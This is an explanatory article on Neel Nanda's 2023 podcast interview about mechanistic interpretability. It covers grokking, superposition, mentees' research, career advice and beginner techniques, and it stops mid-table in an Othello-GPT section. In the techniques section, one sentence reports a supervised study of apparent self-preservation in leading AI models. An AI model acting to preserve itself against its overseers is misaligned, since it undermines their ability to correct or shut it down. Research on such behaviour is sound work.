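# Neel Nanda's 2023 interview on The Inside View: advice for entering mechanistic interpretability

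## The interview and its two main examples, grokking and superposition

In an episode of the podcast The Inside View released on 21 September 2023, host Michaël Trazzi interviewed Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its insides. The episode lasts 124 minutes, according to Podcast Addict's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023). Nanda had studied mathematics at Cambridge, worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, whom he credits with founding the field, and then researched independently before joining DeepMind. In the transcript, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he mentions that he is considering a larger role in leading DeepMind's interpretability team. He was running the team by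 July 2025, when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him.

The interview contains few practical instructions because Nanda had already written them down. When Trazzi asks how a newcomer should begin, Nanda refers listeners to his 2022 getting-started guide. He also condensed that guide into the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon that Apart Research organised. His updated guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, is dated 2 September 2025.

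Nanda told The Inside View that mechanistic interpretability is the study of reverse-engineering the algorithm that a trained network has learned. The field is betting that networks contain structure people can follow, because the algorithms that fit most naturally into a network's architecture are ones that make sense to humans. He counts testing that bet as part of the field's work, since researchers can very easily fool themselves. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in February 2023, he had compared training a network to compiling software. A compiler turns readable source code into machine code that runs well but that hardly anyone can read. Training likewise produces a mass of numbers that does its job, and researchers want to recover the equivalent of the source code. The definition has since loosened. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda concedes that the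 field has no consensus on one, and in a reply to a reader there he treats whether work uses the network's internals and whether it is rigorous as separate questions.

### The parts of a transformer

To follow the interview's two main examples, readers need to know what weights and activations are. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the constants in that series, which are called weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input.

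A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a bank of neurons then processes the result. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the networks below, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score for each possible answer.

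Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. Nanda draws it as a wide central channel with the layers as small detours off the side, each reading from the channel and writing an update back. He prefers this to the usual picture, which puts the layers in the middle, because the vector that skips past a layer is normally much bigger than what the layer adds.

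The channel carries features, which are properties of the input. Nanda's example is the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". A model processing it might detect that the text is in English, that it concerns a European landmark, and that the next word should be a city. The linear representation hypothesis, which Nanda finds the most plausible account, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the vector extends in the "English" direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Part of the argument for the hypothesis is mechanical. A neuron can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, which measures how far a vector extends in some direction, so the next layer can use information in this form immediately.

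If each feature had its own neuron, a researcher could label the neurons one at a time. Nanda thinks image models come fairly close to this, with neurons for car wheels or for a golden retriever's fur. In language models, the same neuron may respond to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to Barack Obama and to list variables in Python code. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition is meant to explain them. This is less of a problem in the grokking network, where Nanda came close to recovering the full algorithm the network had learned.

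### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic-like tasks. At first the networks memorised their training examples and failed on everything else, as small networks often do. Much later, with no new data, they abruptly started getting the unseen examples right, a phenomenon called grokking. Nanda repeats a story, which he cannot vouch for, that the discovery came from a failed run somebody left going over a weekend. Grokking seemed to him ideal for reverse engineering because the networks were tiny and the task was clean.

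In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. There are 12,769 possible pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs, or passes through that training set. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. On the other pairs it stayed low until roughly epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

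Nanda did not know in advance what algorithm he would find. The network turned out to represent numbers as rotations. On The Inside View he illustrates this with a seven-sided shape, where each unit is a seventh of a full turn. Adding 5 and 4 modulo 7 means turning the shape by five sevenths and then by four sevenths. The total is nine sevenths, or one full turn plus two sevenths. A full turn leaves the shape as it was, so the answer is 2, and no division is needed to find the remainder.

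The network still has to convert the final position into an answer. For each candidate answer c it in effect turns the shape back by c steps and takes the cosine of the rotation left over. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when no rotation is left. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 the scores are these:

| Candidate answer | Rotation left over, either way | Score (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | one seventh of a turn | 0.62 |
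| 0 or 4 | two sevenths | −0.22 |
| 5 or 6 | three sevenths | −0.90 |

The same thing happens modulo 113, with the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and it sets how far round the circle each unit goes. The cosine equals 1 only when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, which means that 113 divides k(a + b − c). Since 113 is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a + b − c, which means that c is the right answer.

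The computation has three steps, and each has a home in the network:

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention step and the neurons combine these by the school identities for sums of angles. For instance, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights form cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step needs only a weighted sum.

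For step 1, the embedding can store 113 numbers for each wave, because a has only 113 possible values. The network never learns the sine function. Nanda insists on this because people tend to conclude that the network has taught itself trigonometry. He is impressed instead that training produced a network that uses the sine curve at all.

The main network uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single slow wave would give the right answer very little margin. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and a candidate that is off by one scores 0.998. Adding waves of different frequencies widens the margin, because they all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights on the five, the right answer scores 5 and a candidate off by one scores about −2.

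Periodic patterns in the weights first suggested this algorithm, but patterns alone would be weak evidence. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which grows as the network's answers get worse. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was slightly harmful noise. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing. This is the algorithm Nanda is most confident really exists inside a network. The evidence supports his confidence, though one small circuit for one piece of arithmetic is about as favourable a case as the field could have.

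Knowing the finished algorithm, the team could go back through training and look for its beginnings. They divided the run into three phases.

Memorisation takes up the first 1,400 epochs. The network learns its training pairs by rote and makes no use of the five frequencies.

During circuit formation, the second phase, the network gradually switches from memorisation to rotations while still giving correct answers on the training pairs. The phase lasts from epoch 1,400 to about 9,400. Performance doesn't reveal the switch, because it stays perfect on the training pairs and very poor on the others. The team designed a measure called excluded loss to detect it. They delete the five frequencies from the network's output scores, leave the rest alone, and measure the loss on the training pairs. This hardly affects a memorised solution, which is spread thinly over many frequencies, but it severely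 harms a network that relies on rotations. Early in training, excluded loss is about as low as ordinary training loss. During circuit formation it climbs steadily, and Nanda says that it ends up worse than random guessing, while ordinary training loss stays excellent.

Clean-up runs from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. By then the rotation method works, but leftover memorisation still produces bad answers on pairs outside the training set. Performance on those pairs jumps only once training removes the memorisation. So in Nanda's account, the model learns the rotation method gradually, and the clean-up causes the sudden improvement.

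It is less clear why the network goes through all this, and Nanda told The Inside View that his explanation was "just my guess". He thinks training reaches a memorised solution first because it is easier to get to. But the team trained with weight decay, which steadily pushes all weights towards zero, and the rotation method does the same job with smaller weights. In his view, weight decay therefore slowly favours rotation, and removes the memorised part once rotation is good enough. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint, and that with enough training data the gap between seen and unseen pairs disappeared.

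Later work has supported the guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes how Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit that differ in efficiency under weight decay. They used this account to predict two new effects, which they then observed: ungrokking, where a network falls back into memorisation, and semi-grokking, where late generalisation is only partial. The review also cites Liu and colleagues, who could produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, and who found it outside algorithmic tasks.

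Researchers can compute excluded loss only after they know the finished circuit, which limits its use for forecasting jumps in larger models. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come, and that their analysis of one small task had taken much manual work.

### Superposition

Large language models are harder to reverse-engineer, in large part because of polysemantic neurons. Nanda says that models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, and that nearly all of those facts are irrelevant nearly all of the time. A neuron reserved for Eliezer Yudkowsky would be inactive on more than 99.99% of inputs. Suppose instead that fifty neurons respond to Yudkowsky, and that each also responds to a different set of a hundred other people. When his name appears, all fifty push in the Yudkowsky direction, while their other effects are spread across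 many different people.

In a smaller example, Yudkowsky and the Eiffel Tower each have two neurons, one of which they share. Yudkowsky's name adds 2 in the Yudkowsky direction, while the Eiffel Tower adds only 1. A later layer can separate the two by filtering out small values.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because the directions overlap, features interfere with each other, and the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others.

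Superposition was still a hypothesis that nobody had clearly demonstrated in a neural network when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built one small enough to show it, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated data with 20 features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. One matrix compressed the 20 numbers into 5, its transpose expanded them back to 20, and a ReLU set any negative results to zero. They trained the network to reproduce its input, weighting errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

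When the features were always present, the network represented the five most important in one dimension each and left out the other fifteen. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them by having features share dimensions, starting with the less important ones. Without the ReLU, features never shared dimensions, however rare they were.

In the smallest case, a network stores two features, x and y, in a single dimension. They point in opposite directions, so the network stores only x − y. To recover x, it applies a ReLU, which outputs the stored number if it is positive and zero otherwise. To recover y, it flips the sign and does the same. If x is 0.8 and y is absent, the network stores 0.8 and correctly returns 0.8 for x and 0 for y. Without the ReLU, it would return −0.8 for y, and there would be an error like this every time x appeared. But if both features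 are 0.8, the stored number is zero, and the network returns zero for both.

So sharing does no harm here when one feature appears alone, but it can ruin the result when both appear. If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, both are present with probability p², and exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p). In the transcript, Nanda gives the second figure as "2p minus p squared", which is the probability that at least one is present, but this slip doesn't affect his argument.

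| Chance that each feature is present | Both present | Exactly one present | Collisions, out of all cases with at least one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 in 3 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0198 | 1 in 199 |

If each feature is active independently with probability p, a feature is useful in proportion to p, while two features that share a dimension collide in proportion to p². Sharing a dimension therefore causes little interference relative to its benefit when features are rare, as many are in language, but too much when they are common.

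Real features are not independent, which can further reduce the interference caused by sharing. Nanda points to neurons that detect phrases such as "social security" and "blood pressure", which he and a mentee had found in language models. A single token cannot complete both phrases, so the two features are never active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues saw a corresponding effect in their toy networks, where training tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions and features that always occur together at right angles.

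The most striking result came from a larger version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, where the features settled into a few regular shapes. They formed opposite pairs (half a dimension per feature), triangles (two thirds), tetrahedra (three quarters), pentagons (two fifths) and square antiprisms (three eighths). The ReLU network is roughly solving an old problem about spreading points over a sphere so that they stay far apart, and several of these shapes are known solutions.

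All of this concerns storage, which Nanda distinguishes from computation. A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of about 1,000 dimensions, so it has to compress the tokens' identities and recover them later. This is representational superposition, and it creates no new information. Computational superposition occurs when a network computes a new feature with neurons that it also uses for others. For example, a model may recognise "social security" from "social" followed by "security", which helps it predict the next word because quite different words follow "social media". "Toy Models of Superposition" deals mostly with storage, but Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to output the absolute values of their inputs and found that they could do this simple calculation in superposition.

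Nanda admires the paper, but admits that he would have expected the project to fail because the set-up was so far from a real model. He told The Inside View that he would bet most of the shapes do not occur in real models, and called the geometry "too cute by half". Elhage and colleagues also thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model. That seems right, because the neat shapes appeared when every feature was equally important, equally rare and independent, which is never true of real text.

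Nanda does expect the link between rarity and sharing to carry over. Researchers have since kept building on the toy model. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), small networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency tended to represent the frequent ones better, and adjusting the strength of weight decay changed how much superposition they used. Evidence from real language models was much scarcer in 2023. Nanda found it a little embarrassing that his mentee's paper was basically the first real case study, and he asked listeners to produce more. He suggested, for example, trying to erase a model's memory of the phrase "social security" and counting how many neurons that takes.

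## Whether a newcomer can contribute quickly

When Nanda asks listeners for more case studies, he assumes that newcomers can produce them. He is optimistic about this, partly because few people were competing. Trazzi recalls the field having about five people. Nanda put it at 30 to 50 by 2023 and joked that time was running out to get in early. When he first looked at the field, he thought he could be among its top researchers within a year.

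Newcomers also needed little equipment. Nanda wanted his colleagues at DeepMind to do most of their research on open models, whose weights anyone can download. He thought a company's private models and computing power mattered much less in mechanistic interpretability than in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may become more capable than people.

Nanda counts his lack of a machine-learning background as an advantage. Machine-learning researchers are used to chasing higher scores on standard tests, and he thinks this is the wrong attitude for working out what one model has learned. He may be right about attitudes, but that doesn't make programming experience a handicap.

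### Nanda's own route

Nanda finished his mathematics degree in about 2020 and nearly went into finance. Instead he spent a year on three back-to-back internships, in mathematical theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He told The Inside View that all three were a bit of a mess and that nothing clicked. He then accepted an offer to work under Olah at Anthropic, though he worried the work would be tedious. Olah's praise for some of his ideas persuaded him that he could contribute, but he became sure he wanted to do this work long-term only after he had left, when he worked out how the grokking network did addition.

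Nanda's first independent success came fairly soon, but it came after a year of internships and personal training from Olah, which someone starting from online tutorials doesn't have.

### What his mentees produced

The people Nanda has supervised provide better evidence. Most came through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research then called SERI MATS. At the time of the interview he was seeing nine mentees in the evenings after work and spending about two hours a week on each project. They spent much of their first month working through his getting-started guide. After that they ran their own projects, and he met them weekly to suggest experiments and help when they were stuck. He was pleasantly surprised by how much good research they produced with so little of his time.

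Wes Gurnee of MIT was one of these mentees. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues asked how few neurons it takes to detect a feature. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to test whether the activations contain some piece of information.

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so it can detect a feature that the model itself doesn't compute. For example, a model keeps track of the current and previous tokens, so a probe can detect the phrase "social security" by adding "this token is security" to "the last token was social", even if the model never combines the two. It would do just as well with a meaningless pair of words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited each probe to k neurons, and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a probe still works with one neuron, or three, those neurons are probably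 specialised for the feature.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For 21 two-word phrases, it found many single neurons whose activations distinguished the phrase from its separate words almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the data, as superposition predicts.

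Other features seemed to have a dedicated neuron. In the smallest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, the same test on a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues were cautious about calling such neurons dedicated, because a neuron that seems to detect only French might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

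This was a real contribution, but it is weaker evidence about what beginners can do. Nanda told The Inside View that the probing technique was much more Gurnee's work than his own, and it drew on recent advances in mathematical optimisation. Gurnee evidently brought research skills from elsewhere.

### A result that later researchers corrected

Another mentee, Bilal Chughtai, worked on a puzzle that Nanda had raised at a party. The rotation algorithm did not explain one task from the original grokking experiments, which was combining permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The network receives two shuffles of five cards, for example, and has to name the single shuffle, out of 120, that would have the same effect as doing one after the other. Sam Marks and Joe Benton, who were at the party, suspected that the answer involved representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes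 such operations as matrices. Marks later sent Nanda a first draft of an algorithm.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks solve the task in three steps:

1. They convert each shuffle into a matrix. For five cards, the matrices can be the rotations and reflections of a four-dimensional version of the tetrahedron, which has five corners. Each one rearranges the corners in a different way.
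2. They multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. For each candidate answer, they multiply by the matrix that undoes it and add up the diagonal entries of the result, a sum called the trace. The trace is largest when the candidate exactly cancels the combined shuffle.

For this shape, the trace is the number of corners left in place minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. Addition modulo 113 is a special case where the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is twice the cosine score in the grokking network.

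Several different sets of matrices, called representations, can stand for the same shuffles, and a network could use any of them. This made the task a good test of universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and algorithms when they train on similar tasks. If universality holds, what researchers learn from one small network should carry over to others.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two types of network on seven tasks of this kind, with four random starts each, and ran the five-card task from 50 random starts. They concluded that every network used the same general algorithm, but that which representations the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied from run to run. They could not explain why networks learned one of two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other.

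Chughtai, the newcomer, wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper, which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The central idea came from other people. Nanda developed the complete version of Marks's algorithm and also supervised the project.

On The Inside View, Nanda says that further research suggested the algorithm "might have just been completely wrong". He had not yet read the rebuttal and was leaving it to Chughtai to find out whether it was right. The rebuttal, which he doesn't name, was probably an early version of the work that Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) published that December as *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

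Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that its neurons check where individual cards go, rather than multiplying matrices. Suppose a neuron tests whether the card that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position to position 5. The test succeeds if these two positions are the same. The neuron can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so that the sum is zero only when the positions match. A ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. With 25 such tests, one for each card and final position, the network can identify any shuffle.

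The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the network's answers. If the network counts how many cards a candidate puts in the right place, the right answer scores 5 and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3. Each score is one more than the matching trace in the matrix account.

Stander and colleagues therefore replaced the network's ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to negative sums as well. The loss fell, which their account predicts and the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They also looked for signs of matrix multiplication and found them only for the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number.

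In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons, but that neither had explained how the neurons together produce an answer. They also got similar results when they made the same alterations to a network that the card-checking account could not fit, so the alterations were weaker evidence for that account than they had seemed.

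In their own account, the network learns a small set of vectors, such as the directions of the five corners, which the matrices rearrange among themselves. Each neuron handles one pair of these vectors. This also explained the odd preference for one of the two four-dimensional representations, because a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for that one and at least 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The card-checking explanation gave no guarantee for any network, although a guarantee can also fail because the program is too cautious. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half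 of the networks.

More recently, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a simplified network settles on effectively a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. For tasks like addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, they also proved that a neuron almost always settles on the representation that was strongest in it at the start. That would help explain why different random starts lead to different results.

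Chughtai's observations of the networks have therefore largely held up, though the explanation of how they compute the answer was at best incomplete. The work is still a useful contribution from someone new to the field. But neither an experienced supervisor nor peer review caught the mistake, and other teams took until late 2024 to sort it out, even though the task is far simpler than anything in a language model.

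### Selection, luck and the value of a mentor

The two papers show that some newcomers can contribute within months, but not what share of them do. MATS selects its participants from applicants, and in the interview Nanda discusses projects that led to papers, not those that failed. When he appeared on 80,000 Hours in 2025, host Rob Wiblin said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and that seven were at frontier AI companies and several others had important government or regulatory roles. These figures are impressive, but they don't give a success rate because they leave out good research done elsewhere and projects that failed.

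Nanda was also more modest about his own rise by then. He told 80,000 Hours that it was "mostly luck", and that people who join a small, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced members, largely regardless of how good they are. Wiblin estimated that the field had hundreds of people. Anyone joining now has many more people ahead of them than Nanda did, so one of his main reasons for optimism in 2023 is now weaker.

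The evidence also comes from people who had a mentor. In his 2025 guide, Nanda writes that when he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can give a beginner a research idea, so the beginner doesn't have to master the hardest skill first. Mentors also point out relevant earlier work, press people to drop failing projects, look for errors and later vouch for their mentees to employers. The MATS papers provide little evidence of how well people do without a mentor.

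### Finding a mentor and a job

The 2025 guide is still encouraging. Nanda calls the field unusually easy to learn alone because teaching material is plentiful and experiments give quick results and need only modest computing power. He also says that people completely new to the field can often publish at a top conference after a few months in his part of MATS. These newcomers work full-time, though, and the programme also attracts people with more than a year of interpretability research behind them, and even a few professors.

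Competition for mentors is stiff. Nanda tells anyone who emails him asking for mentorship to apply to MATS. He recommends writing to less prominent researchers, such as a paper's first author instead of the senior author listed last, because they are more likely to have time. He suggests asking to chat about their work or a possible extension of it before asking for anything as demanding as mentorship. On 80,000 Hours he added that he is much more likely to reply to an email if he can do so within a minute, and that he wants people to open with the most impressive things about themselves.

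Getting a job is harder than getting a first paper. Nanda says that employers have little information about applicants and look for evidence that is hard to fake. He considers good public research the best such evidence, and he doesn't think this requires a PhD. He has only an undergraduate degree, and he objects that a PhD takes four to six years that could go into direct experience, although he accepts that it gives people unusual freedom to set their own direction.

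Weak engineering skills are one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down otherwise promising researchers. He means the ability to navigate a large codebase and write code that other people can maintain, which matters more at a big company than in independent research. A short project can succeed with much rougher code, so a good first paper may not demonstrate these skills. Nanda admits he has no great advice on learning them, beyond working on larger codebases and programming alongside someone more experienced.

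## Learning the tools and running first experiments

Beginners need only enough mathematics and programming to run a small experiment and make sense of the result, and can leave large codebases for later. In a short guide to the prerequisites, Nanda and Smith write that most people greatly overestimate how much they need to know. They list linear algebra, the basics of probability and calculus, Python, and PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. Linear algebra matters most, because activations are vectors and a network mostly multiplies them by matrices. As a hard exercise, they suggest writing and training a tiny version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They say that anyone who can do this basically understands the transformer.

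Besides his own guide, Nanda recommends Callum McDougall's ARENA coding tutorials and videos of himself doing research. At the time of the interview, he had posted seven hours of the videos and had another 16 to post. He thinks they are useful because beginners need to learn how to reach a result, and a paper shows only the polished result.

### The study plans of 2022 and 2025

In the 2022 guide, Nanda asks beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the insides of models. A simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, not the hours or days common elsewhere in machine learning, so he sees no sharp line between reading a paper and doing research on it. The plan runs roughly as follows:

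1. Learn enough PyTorch to train a small network that recognises handwritten digits.
2. Write GPT-2 from scratch, without copying and pasting, in a template that comes with tests.
3. Work through McDougall's tutorials on TransformerLens, a library for examining GPT-style models, until at least 80% of the solutions make sense.
4. Replicate and extend a paper, attempt an open problem, or read around the field. Anyone who feels stuck after several weeks should try one of the other options for a few days.

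The 2022 guide sets no deadline for the basics. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, the 2025 guide, Nanda does:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics, or about 200 working hours. Writing a transformer is still essential, and so are the opening ARENA chapters on interpretability.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as repeating a published result on a newer model. After each one, spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what to do differently.
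3. Move on to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each, switch to something else unless the project is going very well.

This order depends on how quickly people get feedback on each skill. They can see within minutes or hours whether their code works, but it takes weeks to find out whether they chose the right experiment and months to find out whether they had a good idea. Nanda therefore wants them to practise the skills with fast feedback first and to "cheat" on the others, for example by borrowing an idea from an existing paper.

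His reading advice has also shifted. In 2022 he preferred understanding a few papers deeply to skimming many. The 2025 guide recommends skimming widely and reading at least one paper in full. He still warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code, which he says is common among academic types. When a reader asked him whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area, he suggested trying some of the basics and said many of his MATS applicants start with a small weekend project.

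The biggest practical change is in model size. The 2022 guide recommends models of up to 2 billion weights, because models too big for a single graphics processor are very awkward to work with. By 2025 Nanda was recommending TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion weights, and another library, nnsight, for larger ones. nnsight's developers also host some models, so a beginner can run experiments on one with 405 billion weights without renting the hardware.

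### What the core techniques show

The 2025 guide lists four essential techniques. Nanda wants beginners to understand each well enough to code it on a small model, with help if necessary. For sparse autoencoders, they only need to use one that someone else trained.

| Technique | What the researcher does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then copies an activation from the first run into the second | If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the activation carries information that the answer depends on |
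| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on activations | Whether they contain a piece of information, but not whether the model uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into many features | Which features are active, including ones nobody thought to look for |
| Maximally activating examples | Searches a large body of text for the passages that activate a neuron or feature most | A first guess at what it detects, which may overlook weaker responses to other things |

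Two more techniques are optional. Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of the network directly raises or lowers the score of a possible next word. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Nanda also recommends methods that don't examine the model's internals, such as changing one detail of a prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in leading models, started with these simpler methods and didn't need more complex ones.

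This list has held up fairly well. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. They released trained versions for popular open models. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful description, so beginners should treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test. Single neurons may also deserve another look. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

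### A first experiment with a baseline

One exercise in the 2025 guide is to find a "happiness" direction in a model such as GPT-2 Small:

1. Ask a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run all 64 through GPT-2 Small and record the residual stream at a middle layer. Leave out each prompt's first token, which often has unusually large activations.
3. Average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract the sad average from the happy average. Call the result v.
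4. While the model continues some new prompts, add αv to its residual stream, where α is a number that sets the strength. Try several values, because the behaviour depends heavily on it.
5. Ask another language model to rate how happy the continuations seem.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, but keeps every average difference between them, including any unrelated to mood. If the happy prompts are mostly about holidays and the sad ones about hospitals, v will partly be a direction for holidays.

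Suppose the average rating rises from 4 out of 10 to 6. This may be because any large push to the residual stream makes the model ramble, and the rater gives rambling text a 6. To check, the researcher can repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length as v. They can also shuffle the 64 prompts, split them into two arbitrary groups of 32, subtract the averages as before, and scale the result to the same length. If these vectors also raise the rating to 6, the increase isn't specific to the happiness direction. If they leave it near 4 while v raises it to 6, and subtracting v lowers it, the evidence that v captures happiness is much stronger.

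Something similar happened with RMU, a method for making a model forget what it has learned. According to the 2025 guide, RMU's developers claimed to have found a meaningful steering vector. Later work showed that a random vector worked just as well, because the method only needed a vector large enough to break the model.

Nanda wants researchers to test whether steering is useful by comparing it with what people would otherwise do, usually changing the prompt. A comparison with a random vector can't show this. If a cheerful opening sentence raises the rating to 8, the vector may still reveal something about the model, but it is a poor way to make the model cheerful. Researchers should also put as much effort into tuning the alternative as into tuning their own method.

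### Confirming, breaking and exploring

Nanda described three modes of research to The Inside View. Sometimes he has a guess about what a model is doing, works out what else should be true if he is right, and runs experiments to confirm it. When the experiments go very well, he worries about wishful thinking and looks for experiments that would prove him wrong. Sometimes he is too confused to have a guess, so he plots things and follows his curiosity to gain what he calls surface area, meaning knowledge and intuition about the problem. He credits this undirected exploration with his biggest insights.

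The 2025 guide treats exploration as a separate stage that often takes more than half of a project. Nanda reassures beginners that they don't need a plan at this point, as long as they are learning something. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes if experiments run quickly.

He also thinks people underestimate how useful hypotheses are. He says a researcher who can set a five-minute timer and come up with four explanations is in a much stronger position than one who comes up with none, though he then suggests that two may be ideal. The explanations are probably all wrong, but they give the researcher ideas for experiments.

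Trazzi objected that Nanda had said roughly the opposite on another podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, where he repeatedly stressed that researchers must be willing to be surprised. Nanda replied that both are true. A hypothesis helps people get started and gives them some momentum, but they have to drop it when the evidence contradicts it. It is also hard to notice a surprise without having expected anything.

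This is a good answer, but researchers may still look only for what they expect. In the five-card task, for example, the network's scores fitted the card-checking and matrix explanations equally well. To guard against this, the 2025 guide advises researchers to assume, while exploring, that the most likely explanation is one they haven't thought of yet. It also advises them to spend five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be false before testing it, then turn the list into experiments.

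### Othello-GPT and the puzzle of the linear probes

Nanda's work on Othello-GPT shows how having an expectation can make a surprise useful. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them over. Researchers had trained a language model on lists of moves to predict the next move, then found that they could read the state of the board from its activations. Nanda said this caused excitement because it suggested that a model trained only to predict the next token can learn a real model of the world, not just surface statistics.

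But linear probes, which test for a direction meaning "this square is black", did not work, and the researchers had to use more complicated, nonlinear ones. This was odd because, if the linear representation hypothesis is right, a model that represents the board should have such a direction. Nanda found that the model instead had directions for "this disc belongs to the player whose turn it is" and "this disc belongs to the opponent".

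To see why the original probes failed, let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Turn | Disc | m | t |
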